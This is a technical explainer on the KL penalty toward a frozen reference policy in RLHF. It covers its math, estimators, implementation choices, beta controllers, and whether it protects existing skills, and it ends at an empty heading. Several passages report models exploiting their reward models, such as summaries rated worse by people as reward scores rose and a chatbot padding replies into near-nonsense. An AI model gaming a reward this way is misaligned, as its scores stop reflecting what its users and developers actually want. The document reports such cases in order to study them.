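# The KL penalty to a reference policy in RLHF and how well it preserves a model's existing skills

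## What the KL penalty is and what it is meant to protect

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to write replies that earn a high score from a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. This training can change the model substantially, so developers usually add a KL penalty, a deduction from the score that grows as the model's replies become less typical of a frozen earlier copy. Whether the penalty also preserves skills the model already had, such as translation, arithmetic or answering questions about a passage, depends a good deal on what exactly it measures and which prompts it is measured on.

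### How a model reaches the RLHF stage

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. Most of what people call a model's skills comes from this stage. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could translate, summarise, answer questions and do some common-sense reasoning without being trained specifically for those tasks. Korbak defines a capability as the ability to do a task that people care about, as measured by a benchmark score.

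The resulting base model is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step in fixing this. People write example replies to prompts, and the model goes through the same next-token training on those replies to produce the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models, with about 13,000 prompts.

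Next comes the reward model. Labelers see several replies to one prompt (between four and nine at a time for InstructGPT) and rank them. The reward model takes in a prompt x and a reply y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). For every pair of replies in a ranking, training pushes down the loss

−log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a labeler would pick one reply over the other.

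Reinforcement learning then starts. The model is now usually called the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability. The policy starts out as a copy of the SFT model. It generates a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply without a human having to read it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. InstructGPT's run used about 31,000 prompts and, for the largest model, 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. So a stage that uses under 2% of the pretraining compute could damage what the model learned in pretraining.

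InstructGPT (2022) used SFT first and reinforcement learning second. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same order as common practice wherever developers can train a reliable reward model, and reports that it typically gets the best results.

### KL divergence and its two directions

To penalise drift, developers need a number for it. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes:

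KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all outcomes y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same. KL(P || Q) and KL(Q || P) usually differ, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one.

KL divergence is asymmetric, so the order of the two policies matters. *Reverse KL*, KL(policy || reference), compares the trained policy with the reference policy, which is the frozen copy. It is the average, over the trained policy's replies, of the log of how much more likely each reply is under the policy than under the reference. *Forward KL*, KL(reference || policy), averages over the reference's replies and uses the log of how much more likely each is under the reference than under the policy. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible replies, to which the reference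 gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy, after some training, gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Reply | Reference | Trained policy | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.2355 | 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.1682 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811 | 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.1216 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.0693 | 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.1386 |
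| Sum | | | about 0.085 nats | about 0.092 nats |

The two sums are close because the change is mild, but they differ greatly when the policy drops a reply altogether. With trained probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, reverse KL is about 0.24 nats, while forward KL is infinite because the reference still produces reply C a fifth of the time. The usual RLHF penalty is the reverse form. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular regulariser as of 2026 and says most RLHF implementations use it.

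The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy it started as. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses KL differently when it describes SFT as minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL. There, KL compares the policy with the ideal policy for the new task, which training is trying to reach.

### The penalised objective

Write π for the policy, π_ref for the reference policy and β for the coefficient, a number that developers choose. The RLHF stage then looks for the policy that maximises

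average over training prompts x of [ expected r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ) ]

where the expectation is over replies y that the policy itself generates. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.

In the three-reply example, suppose the reward model scores reply A at 1 and the others at 0. Moving from the reference probabilities to the trained ones raises expected reward from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 0.2, while the penalty is 0.085β. At β = 1, the gain is well above the penalty. At β = 3, the penalty is about 0.26, which exceeds the gain, although a smaller shift towards A would still be worthwhile. The policy can therefore still drift from the reference if the gain in reward is large enough.

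The average also covers only the prompts in the current reinforcement learning run, so the penalty does not directly measure changes in skills that those prompts don't require.

### Which frozen copy

Developers have to choose the reference policy. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) defines it as the model before the RLHF stage, which is usually the SFT model. Lambert also says the instruction-tuned model is the most common choice, though an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint is sometimes used instead. Developers could also use the base model.

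The choice of reference matters for skills because the penalty is lowest, at zero, when the policy equals the reference. If the SFT model used as the reference has already lost some ability, a policy with exactly the same gap incurs no penalty for it, so the penalty cannot restore that ability. It even works mildly against recovery, because a policy that moved back towards the base model on the training prompts would be penalized.

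SFT sometimes erases much of a model's existing skill. Lambert recounts a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues that trained a model on a navigation task, then tested it on a variant that replaced absolute directions with relative ones. The starting model got 80.8% of steps right on the variant. SFT on the original task lowered that to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a milder version of this contrast in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned scientific question answering faster with SFT than with reinforcement learning but forgot more and kept less of its internal circuitry.

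*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theorem as an explanation. In a simplified model of training, run to convergence, SFT leaves the policy with probability only on the solution strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training task. The amount of forgetting should then depend on how well the demonstrations fit the model, and the paper's experiments suggest that it does. With demonstrations from Qwen3-32B, the related model Qwen3-14B-Base forgot much less broadly than Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of very hard science questions, the Qwen model after SFT even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. These results come from SFT on fairly narrow tasks, and the broad mix of demonstrations used to train a general assistant may well do less harm.

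Later reinforcement learning can sometimes recover skills that a model lost during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports this for out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which are unlike the training data. But if the KL penalty uses the SFT model as its reference, the reward would have to drive the recovery while the penalty pulled the policy back toward the model that had lost the skills.

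Anchoring to the base model avoids this problem, but the base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the penalty would also resist the changes that developers want. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the SFT model with GPT-3 as the reference in their runs on the strength of the penalty, they got similar results. This is weak evidence that the choice of reference won't fix forgetting on its own, since it comes from a single remark about one family of 2022 models.

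### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Forgetting is a drop in performance on tasks the model could do before the current training. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses the older term "catastrophic forgetting" when learning something new badly degrades earlier knowledge. The term covers any kind of training on any new task.

The alignment tax is the loss of performance on other tasks that comes with alignment training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the worry that aligned models may turn out weaker than raw ones. Its test involved no reinforcement learning, and instead measured the coding ability of language models of several sizes with and without a long prompt of example conversations. The prompt made the smaller models worse and those with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the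 term to RLHF, after their PPO models fell below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. They argued that the tax matters in practice because it encourages people to use the unaligned but more capable model.

These are early results on models long since replaced. Work from 2025 on, including *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, has generally found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but this comparison doesn't show how much the KL penalty contributes. Lambert attributes much of reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to training on the model's own replies, and says that resistance exists even without a KL penalty.

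A model's benchmark score can also drop when it has only changed how it presents its answers and hasn't lost a skill. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed the score far more than their alignment prompt did.

### Two jobs for one penalty

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", not to protect benchmark scores. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores can be badly wrong for replies unlike any in that set. Reinforcement learning is very good at finding such replies. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Quality rose at first, then fell while the quality predicted by the reward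 model kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. Better models still have this problem. Lambert's current list of symptoms includes repeated text, sudden changes of language and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and extremely wrong.

Preserving existing skills is a separate goal from preventing the policy from exploiting the reward model, though both seem to require staying close to the old model. The policy exploits the reward model on the training prompts, where the penalty measures drift, but lost skills show up on other prompts. A coefficient can therefore be strong enough to prevent this exploitation while providing little assurance that the model can still translate well.

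Historically, the concern with preserving skills came first. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory. They penalised departures from a frozen copy of the first network, with the stated aim of retaining what it had learned from data. Without the frozen copy's influence, the average probability that the original network gave to the notes of new melodies fell to about 0.026, roughly what random choice among its 38 options would give. The penalised versions stayed above that level over three million training steps. The penalty's first use on a pretrained sequence model therefore preserved some of what the network had learned, though the test covered the same kind of melody as the training.

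Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the KL penalty to chatbots learning from logged conversations. One bot trained without the penalty learned to ask a question every turn and fill every reply to the maximum length, in sentences that barely made sense. The penalised bots stayed fluent and became more cheerful. People rated them higher than the unpenalised bots, but their quality ratings were no better than the original model's.

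Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, credited Jaques with the idea and applied it to GPT-2, with β either fixed or adjusted by a simple controller. They wanted the penalty to keep replies varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. In their style-writing tasks, labelers judged only the style, so the penalty had a third purpose, closer to preserving a skill, of keeping the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues used the supervised summariser as the reference and kept the first two purposes. In 2025, *RL's Razor* described the penalty in language model training as a heuristic for stable optimisation or against reward hacking, with skill retention not among its usual purposes.

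When benchmark scores fell during InstructGPT's RLHF training, Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the objective to recover them, rather than relying on the KL penalty. The new term was ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, and they named the variant PPO-ptx. They kept the KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

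## How the penalty is computed, per token and per reply

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to whole replies. A language model outputs probabilities one token at a time, so training code computes the penalty from these. Developers do this in several ways and call them all the KL penalty, but they differ in how strongly they pull the policy back towards the reference, and at which tokens.

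### From whole replies to single tokens

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so for a reply y of T tokens

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_T

where ℓ_t = log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t), and y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Reverse KL is the average of the left-hand side over replies that the policy generates, so it is also the average of the right-hand side. Now fix one prefix y_<t and average ℓ_t over the tokens the policy might produce next. That average is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after that prefix. Averaging over prefixes too gives the chain rule:

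KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ) = Σ_t E over y_<t from π [ KL( π(·|x, y_<t) || π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

The sequence KL exactly equals the sum of the expected token-level KLs, as long as the prefixes come from the policy. This condition matters for retention because a passage that the policy no longer writes adds nothing to the sum, however badly the policy would now continue it. If training has led a model to stop working through arithmetic problems step by step, the penalty does not reflect any damage to its ability to carry out the later steps.

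An exact token-level KL requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, call this infeasible for large models because of GPU memory. Most code uses only the token that the policy actually produced. In the version common with PPO, the reward at position t is

r_t = s_t − β( log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

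where s_t is the task score, usually zero until the last token. Suppose the policy gives a token probability 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.3. Then ℓ_t is ln 3, about 1.1 nats, and with β = 0.05 the position loses about 0.055 of reward. If the policy gives 0.2 to a token to which the reference gives 0.5, ℓ_t is about −0.92 and the position gains 0.046. Single tokens can therefore earn a bonus, and only the expected value over the policy's own samples can't go below zero.

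The code subtracts one log probability from another, so both have to be repeatable. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, makes the KL penalty unreliable because the same model gives the same token a different probability on each pass. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) switched it off for this reason in their open reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

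### Sum or mean

By the chain rule, the penalty for a reply is a sum over its tokens, but much code divides that sum by the number of tokens. The effect depends on what else the code divides. The GRPO objective given in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens of a reply. This leaves the trade-off between reward and penalty within a reply unchanged, but makes each token of a short reply count for more than each token of a long one.

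Averaging only the KL penalty over a reply's tokens, and not the reward, makes the penalty much weaker than summing it. For example, if a 500-token reply has a total drift of 10 nats and β = 0.05, the summed penalty lowers the reward by 0.5. The mean is 0.02 nats per token, which lowers the reward by only 0.001. Matching the summed penalty would require β = 25. Coefficients from two codebases are therefore hard to compare unless both treat length the same way.

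The sum and the mean also differ in how they penalize long replies. If every token drifts by 0.02 nats, a 1,000-token reply gets twice the penalty of a 500-token reply under the sum and the same penalty under the mean. Under the mean, a policy can lower its penalty by padding. If the 500-token reply gains 500 more tokens on which the policy and the reference agree, its mean falls to 0.01 nats while its sum stays at 10.

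Neither the total for the reply nor the mean per token shows where in the reply the drift happened. Ten nats over 500 tokens, a mean of 0.02, could be 0.02 nats at every position, or 5 nats at each of two positions and nothing anywhere else. At 0.02 nats, the policy gives a token about 1.02 times the probability that the reference does. At 5 nats, it gives the token about 148 times the reference's probability, so the reference can't have given it more than a 0.7% chance. In the second case the policy twice did something that the reference almost never does, and a few tokens often decide whether an answer is right, such as the choice of method, a minus sign, or the language of the first word. A small average is therefore weak evidence that a skill is intact, and a developer who wants to catch such changes would have to log the largest per-token values as well.

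*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) proposes relaxing the penalty at such points. According to the summary in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), ignoring the penalty on critical tokens can boost exploration. That makes sense for learning something new, since the penalty is largest where the policy has to try an unfamiliar move. For retention it looks riskier, because it removes the pull toward the reference policy at the places where one changed choice could disable an old skill. Better exploration on the new task doesn't show whether old skills suffer, and none of the other papers in this section tests that.

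### Three estimators of the same divergence

John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, described three ways to estimate the divergence from samples in a 2020 blog post, and they are still the standard options. With ℓ = log(π/π_ref) for the sampled token or reply, they are

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

The earlier example with three possible replies shows how they behave. The reference gives the replies probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trained policy gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

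| Reply | Policy's probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average over the policy's replies | | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

The true reverse KL is 0.085 nats. On average, k1 and k3 equal this value and k2 is slightly off. But k1 can be positive or negative for individual samples, while k3 is never negative and varies less when the two distributions are close, so many people prefer k3.

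The k3 estimate is too low when the policy completely stops producing something the reference can produce. If the policy's probabilities become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the true reverse KL is about 0.24 nats, but k3 averages only 0.036. Liu and colleagues note that k3 is unbiased only if the policy can still produce everything the reference produces. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the condition holds in theory, but the rare tokens that carry the correction may never appear in a finite sample. Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a narrow bell curve and estimated its divergence from a wide one, which has a true value of 1.13. In four runs, k1 was always within 0.01 of that value, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98. Developers who track drift with k3 may therefore get too low a reading when the policy has almost stopped producing things the reference still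 produces, which is the case that most resembles forgetting.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO code usually subtracts the penalty estimate from the reward score, treating it as a fixed number, so the learning algorithm handles it like any other reward. GRPO instead adds the estimate to the loss as a separate term and differentiates it directly. The two methods are not equivalent in general.

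The gradient of reverse KL, which is what the penalty ought to follow, is

E over y from π [ ℓ(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Minimising the penalty pushes each sampled reply's log probability down or up in proportion to its log-ratio ℓ. Replies that the policy produces more often than the reference become less likely, and those it produces less often become more likely. Every implementation applies some multiplier to ∇ log π, so Liu and colleagues compare the multipliers. The multiplier is the KL estimate itself when the penalty is in the reward, and the estimate's derivative with respect to log π when the penalty is in the loss.

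| Implementation | Multiplier | At ℓ = 0.02 | At ℓ = 5 | At ℓ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ℓ | 0.02 | 5 | −5 |
| k2 in the loss | ℓ | 0.02 | 5 | −5 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − exp(−ℓ) | 0.0198 | 0.993 | −147 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss both give the true reverse-KL gradient if the replies come from the current policy. Putting k1 in the loss gives no penalty, even though k1 is a good estimate of the KL's value. Its gradient averages to zero because the probabilities of all replies must add up to 1, so the term contributes only noise.

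GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, where its gradient matches the true one only near ℓ = 0. If the 500-token reply's 10 nats are spread evenly across all its tokens, k3 pulls the policy back almost exactly as hard as it should. If they sit in two tokens of 5 nats each, it pulls about a fifth as hard. Ordinary GRPO therefore already weakens the penalty where the policy departs most from the reference, probably without most users intending it.

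k3 makes the opposite error on a token that the policy now avoids but happens to sample, pulling far too hard. Shah and colleagues work out that, on average, the k3 loss follows the gradient of *forward* KL at each token, on prefixes that the policy wrote. Forward KL grows steeply when the policy stops doing something the reference does, so this unintended effect might seem good for retention.

### What the choice does to benchmark scores

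Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Two of the four combinations of estimator and placement failed. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for Llama at every coefficient except 0.1 and for Qwen at the larger coefficients.

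The other two combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably. Shah and colleagues gave the resulting models two mathematics tests, as well as college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. None of the MMLU material was in the training. The accuracies below are percentages for β = 0.05.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, k1 in reward | Qwen, k3 in loss | Llama before | Llama, k1 in reward | Llama, k3 in loss |
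|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 32.6 | 48.1 | 41.9 |
| MATH² | 22.6 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 9.7 | 22.6 | 19.3 |
| Physics | 28.2 | 50.8 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| Chemistry | 25.0 | 43.1 | 37.3 | 30.6 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Biology | 39.8 | 64.7 | 52.5 | 59.2 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

The version with the correct gradient scored higher on every test. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 19% outside mathematics and 6% on the mathematics tests. For Llama, it was 4% outside mathematics and 16% on the mathematics tests. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient. In a further Qwen run at β = 0.1, this scored 59% on biology, compared with 44% for k3 in the loss alone.

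This is the closest any of these papers comes to testing retention, but it isn't very close. The science scores rose during the mathematics training, so there was no forgetting for the penalty to prevent, and the three science tests have only 113 to 165 questions each. Shah and colleagues also don't give science scores for a model trained with no penalty, and a weaker penalty did better than a stronger one on all five tests. The results do support the claim that two runs with the same stated coefficient can differ by 12 points on an untrained subject because of how the code computes the penalty. Closeness to the reference doesn't explain the gap, since the models with k3 in the loss stayed nearer to the reference by forward KL, on both biology and mathematics, and still scored lower.

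Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GRPO and a much larger coefficient, 0.5, on mathematics models from the Qwen2.5 family. They averaged scores on three general tests, ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 15.4 and reached 54.1 after training without a penalty. With k1 in the loss it reached 51.5, about what we would expect from a term that has little effect on training. It reached only 24.5 with k2 in the loss and 25.5 with k3, so the correct gradient, from k2, did no better than the biased one, from k3, and both prevented most of the gain. The starting model scored 18.2% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would get about 25%, so its low scores probably reflect trouble with the answer format more than missing knowledge. If so, the penalty mainly kept the model from correcting its formatting.

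Both proofs about the gradient assume that the replies come from the current policy. In practice, code often makes several updates on one batch of replies, or has other machines generate them with a slightly older copy of the policy. PPO's correction for this mismatch covers a penalty in the reward, but a penalty in the loss needs its own correction, which Liu and colleagues say most code omits. When Shah and colleagues trained on replies from a policy well behind the current one, training was unstable without a penalty, and either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, with β = 0.005, stabilized it.

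Libraries now offer several of these versions. Verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL all support k1 in the reward, and OpenRLHF also supports k2 in the loss. Verl also has a hybrid that logs the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. A report that gives only the coefficient leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge how tightly the penalty held the policy to the reference.

### Charging a token for what comes after it

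The proof by Liu and colleagues treats a whole reply as a single action. Real code works token by token, and then even k2 in the loss misses part of the gradient. The chain rule sums the per-token KL over prefixes that the policy generates, so an early token affects the KL at its own position and, by changing what comes next, at every later position. A penalty in the loss, in the form that GRPO uses, accounts only for the effect at the token's own position.

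Yao and colleagues add the missing part to GRPO. Their method, FRPO, gives token t the weight

(r − μ)/σ − β(ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T)

where r is the reply's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of replies to the same prompt. Take the 500-token reply again, with its two jumps of 5 nats at positions 10 and 400. The ordinary GRPO penalty acts at those two positions only. In FRPO, each of the first ten tokens carries a charge of 10 nats, tokens 11 to 400 carry 5, and the rest carry nothing. A penalty in the reward already does much the same in PPO, where later rewards count towards earlier tokens.

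Simply moving GRPO's penalty into the reward doesn't work, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every reply in a group is correct, the rewards before the penalty are equal, and only the KL differences separate the replies. The division scales those differences to a standard size and cancels β, so on easy prompts the pull towards the reference would be equally strong whatever coefficient the developer chose. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that a penalty inside the normalised reward distorts GRPO's objective, and in their experiments this version collapsed for all three models they trained. Shah and colleagues had stable runs with k1 in the reward, probably because their algorithms subtract a group average without dividing by the spread.

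Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. On the 2025 AIME, a hard school competition, the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 45.2% with FRPO, 27.5% with GRPO without a penalty, and 22.0% with the penalty in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the penalty in the loss, scoring 50.9% against 42.2% with FRPO. Penalizing early tokens for later drift could plausibly protect skills that depend on how a reply begins, but all six benchmarks are mathematical, like the training data, so the comparison doesn't test how well the models retain other skills.

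## Setting the strength of the penalty, by hand and by feedback

Developers have to choose β, but its value means little by itself because codebases sum or average the KL differently and because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. If a reward model's scores double, the same β makes the penalty half as strong relative to the reward. To deal with this, Ziegler and colleagues scaled and shifted the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's replies. With β = 0.03, their value for summarising Reddit posts, the penalty for a drift of 10 nats is 0.3 standard deviations of the reward. They used 0.1 for news articles, so the penalty for the same drift is a full standard deviation.

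Papers also write the objective in different ways. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which tested preference labels from a language model in place of human ones, multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the KL by β. Dividing through by 1 − β gives the usual form with a coefficient of β/(1 − β). The two coefficients are nearly the same when β is 0.05, but a β of 0.5 corresponds to a usual coefficient of 1.

### Choosing the drift and letting β follow

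Even with the reward scale fixed, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. A likely reason is that β determines the best trade-off between reward and drift, but training can stop well before a run reaches it. In a test with a 124-million-parameter model and an automatic sentiment score as the reward, after two million training replies their policies still earned clearly less reward than the best achievable at the same KL. Longer training largely closed the gap.

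These differences made models hard to compare, since a higher reward might only mean that one run had drifted further. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed the KL they wanted and let a controller change β during training:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The error e is the measured KL's relative deviation from the target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 14, the relative error of 0.4 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes about 35 updates to double. A measured KL of 100 nats would also raise β by 2%, so the controller responds no faster to a severe overshoot than to a mild one. The style-writing runs had about 1,950 batches of replies, so if β changed once per batch, 35 updates was a small part of the run.

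Ziegler and colleagues called this a proportional controller in log space. But each update multiplies the previous β, so β accumulates all past errors, which control engineers would call integral control. Such controllers tend to overshoot. At the start of training the policy equals the reference and the KL is zero, so β falls by 2% per update until the KL reaches 8 nats. If that takes 100 updates, β is then about 13% of its starting value. Once the KL passes the target, the controller needs about another 100 updates at the maximum rate to return β to its starting value.

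Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, in continuations of only 24 tokens. Ten nats is about 0.4 nats per token, and it means that a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference. A policy held at a KL target can therefore still be far from the reference. The controller makes the amount of drift predictable, but the developer still has to decide how much is acceptable.

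Other researchers adopted the controller with small changes. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.1, which cuts the doubling time to about 18 updates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) still described adjusting β to keep the KL near a target as something developers often do. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies β by exp(α(KL − target)), where α sets the speed. It does not clip the error, so a large overshoot produces a large correction, but it keeps β between fixed upper and lower bounds.

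### A target as a limit on drift

A KL target is closely related to a limit on the KL, where a developer looks for the policy that earns the highest reward with a KL of at most δ instead of subtracting a penalty. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the penalty as another form of this problem, with the coefficient as the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per nat at which the best policy has a KL of exactly δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the solution has the same form under a limit as under a penalty. In both cases, the best policy's probability for each reply is the reference probability times an exponential of the reward divided by the coefficient, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

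The three-reply example makes the correspondence concrete. Only reply A, to which the reference gives a probability of 0.5, earns a reward, of 1.

| β | Best probability for reply A | Reverse KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.328 |

A KL limit of 0.111 nats gives the same policy as β = 1. If the reward for A doubles to 2, β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.88 and about three times the drift, while the limit still gives 0.73. The practical reason to choose a KL value instead of a coefficient is that it allows the same amount of drift when the reward model changes. Lambert describes much of the work on RLHF training as deciding how to use a "KL budget".

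Ziegler's controller approximates the solution of the constrained problem. While the drift is below the target, β shrinks towards zero, so the penalty limits reward optimization less and less. When the drift is above the target, β rises. In the lecture, Lambert also mentions later work on constrained reinforcement learning by Stooke and colleagues (2020), who used full PID controllers for the multiplier. These respond to the current error and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated error, which should reduce the overshoot described above.

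Limiting drift does not improve a bad reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection, calling KL control a "last-resort hedge" because the policy still maximises the same faulty score within a smaller region. The objection matters less for preserving existing skills, where the purpose is to keep the policy close to the reference.

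### Limits on each step

Adjusting a KL coefficient by feedback predates RLHF for language models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO with two ways of keeping updates small. The first is clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. The second is a KL penalty with an adaptive coefficient, β. After each policy update, the algorithm halves β if the KL is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the KL is above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01 nats, β therefore stays the same when the KL is between about 0.0067 and 0.015 nats. This rule can change β as much in one update as Ziegler's controller can in about 35. Schulman and colleagues found that the starting value of β hardly mattered, because the rule corrected it quickly.

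"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also explains why a fixed coefficient is awkward. An earlier algorithm, TRPO, used a hard limit because it is hard to find one β that works across different problems, or even throughout a single problem, where conditions change as the policy learns. In the paper's own comparison, adapting β helped only slightly. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74 and the best fixed one 0.72. Clipping averaged 0.82, and training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. These tasks used small networks, so the scores are little guide to language models, but they help explain why clipping became PPO's standard safeguard.

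This rule measures the KL between the policy and its own version from just before the update, whereas Ziegler's rule measures it against the frozen reference. If successive updates push in the same direction, the total KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so ten updates of 0.01 nats each can produce a total KL of about 1 nat. Limiting the KL of each update therefore controls how quickly the policy moves away from the reference, but not how far it eventually goes.

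Several recent methods that look like KL constraints also limit only single steps. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a projection that moves the policy's next-token distribution back to the edge of the allowed region whenever an update takes it too far from that of the policy that generated the replies. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO's clipping measures the size of a change from a single sampled token, which is a noisy estimate of how much the whole distribution moved. Better control of each step may well make training more stable, but a developer who replaces the reference penalty with one of these methods no longer has a term that pulls the policy back towards its original behaviour.

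### When the penalty takes over

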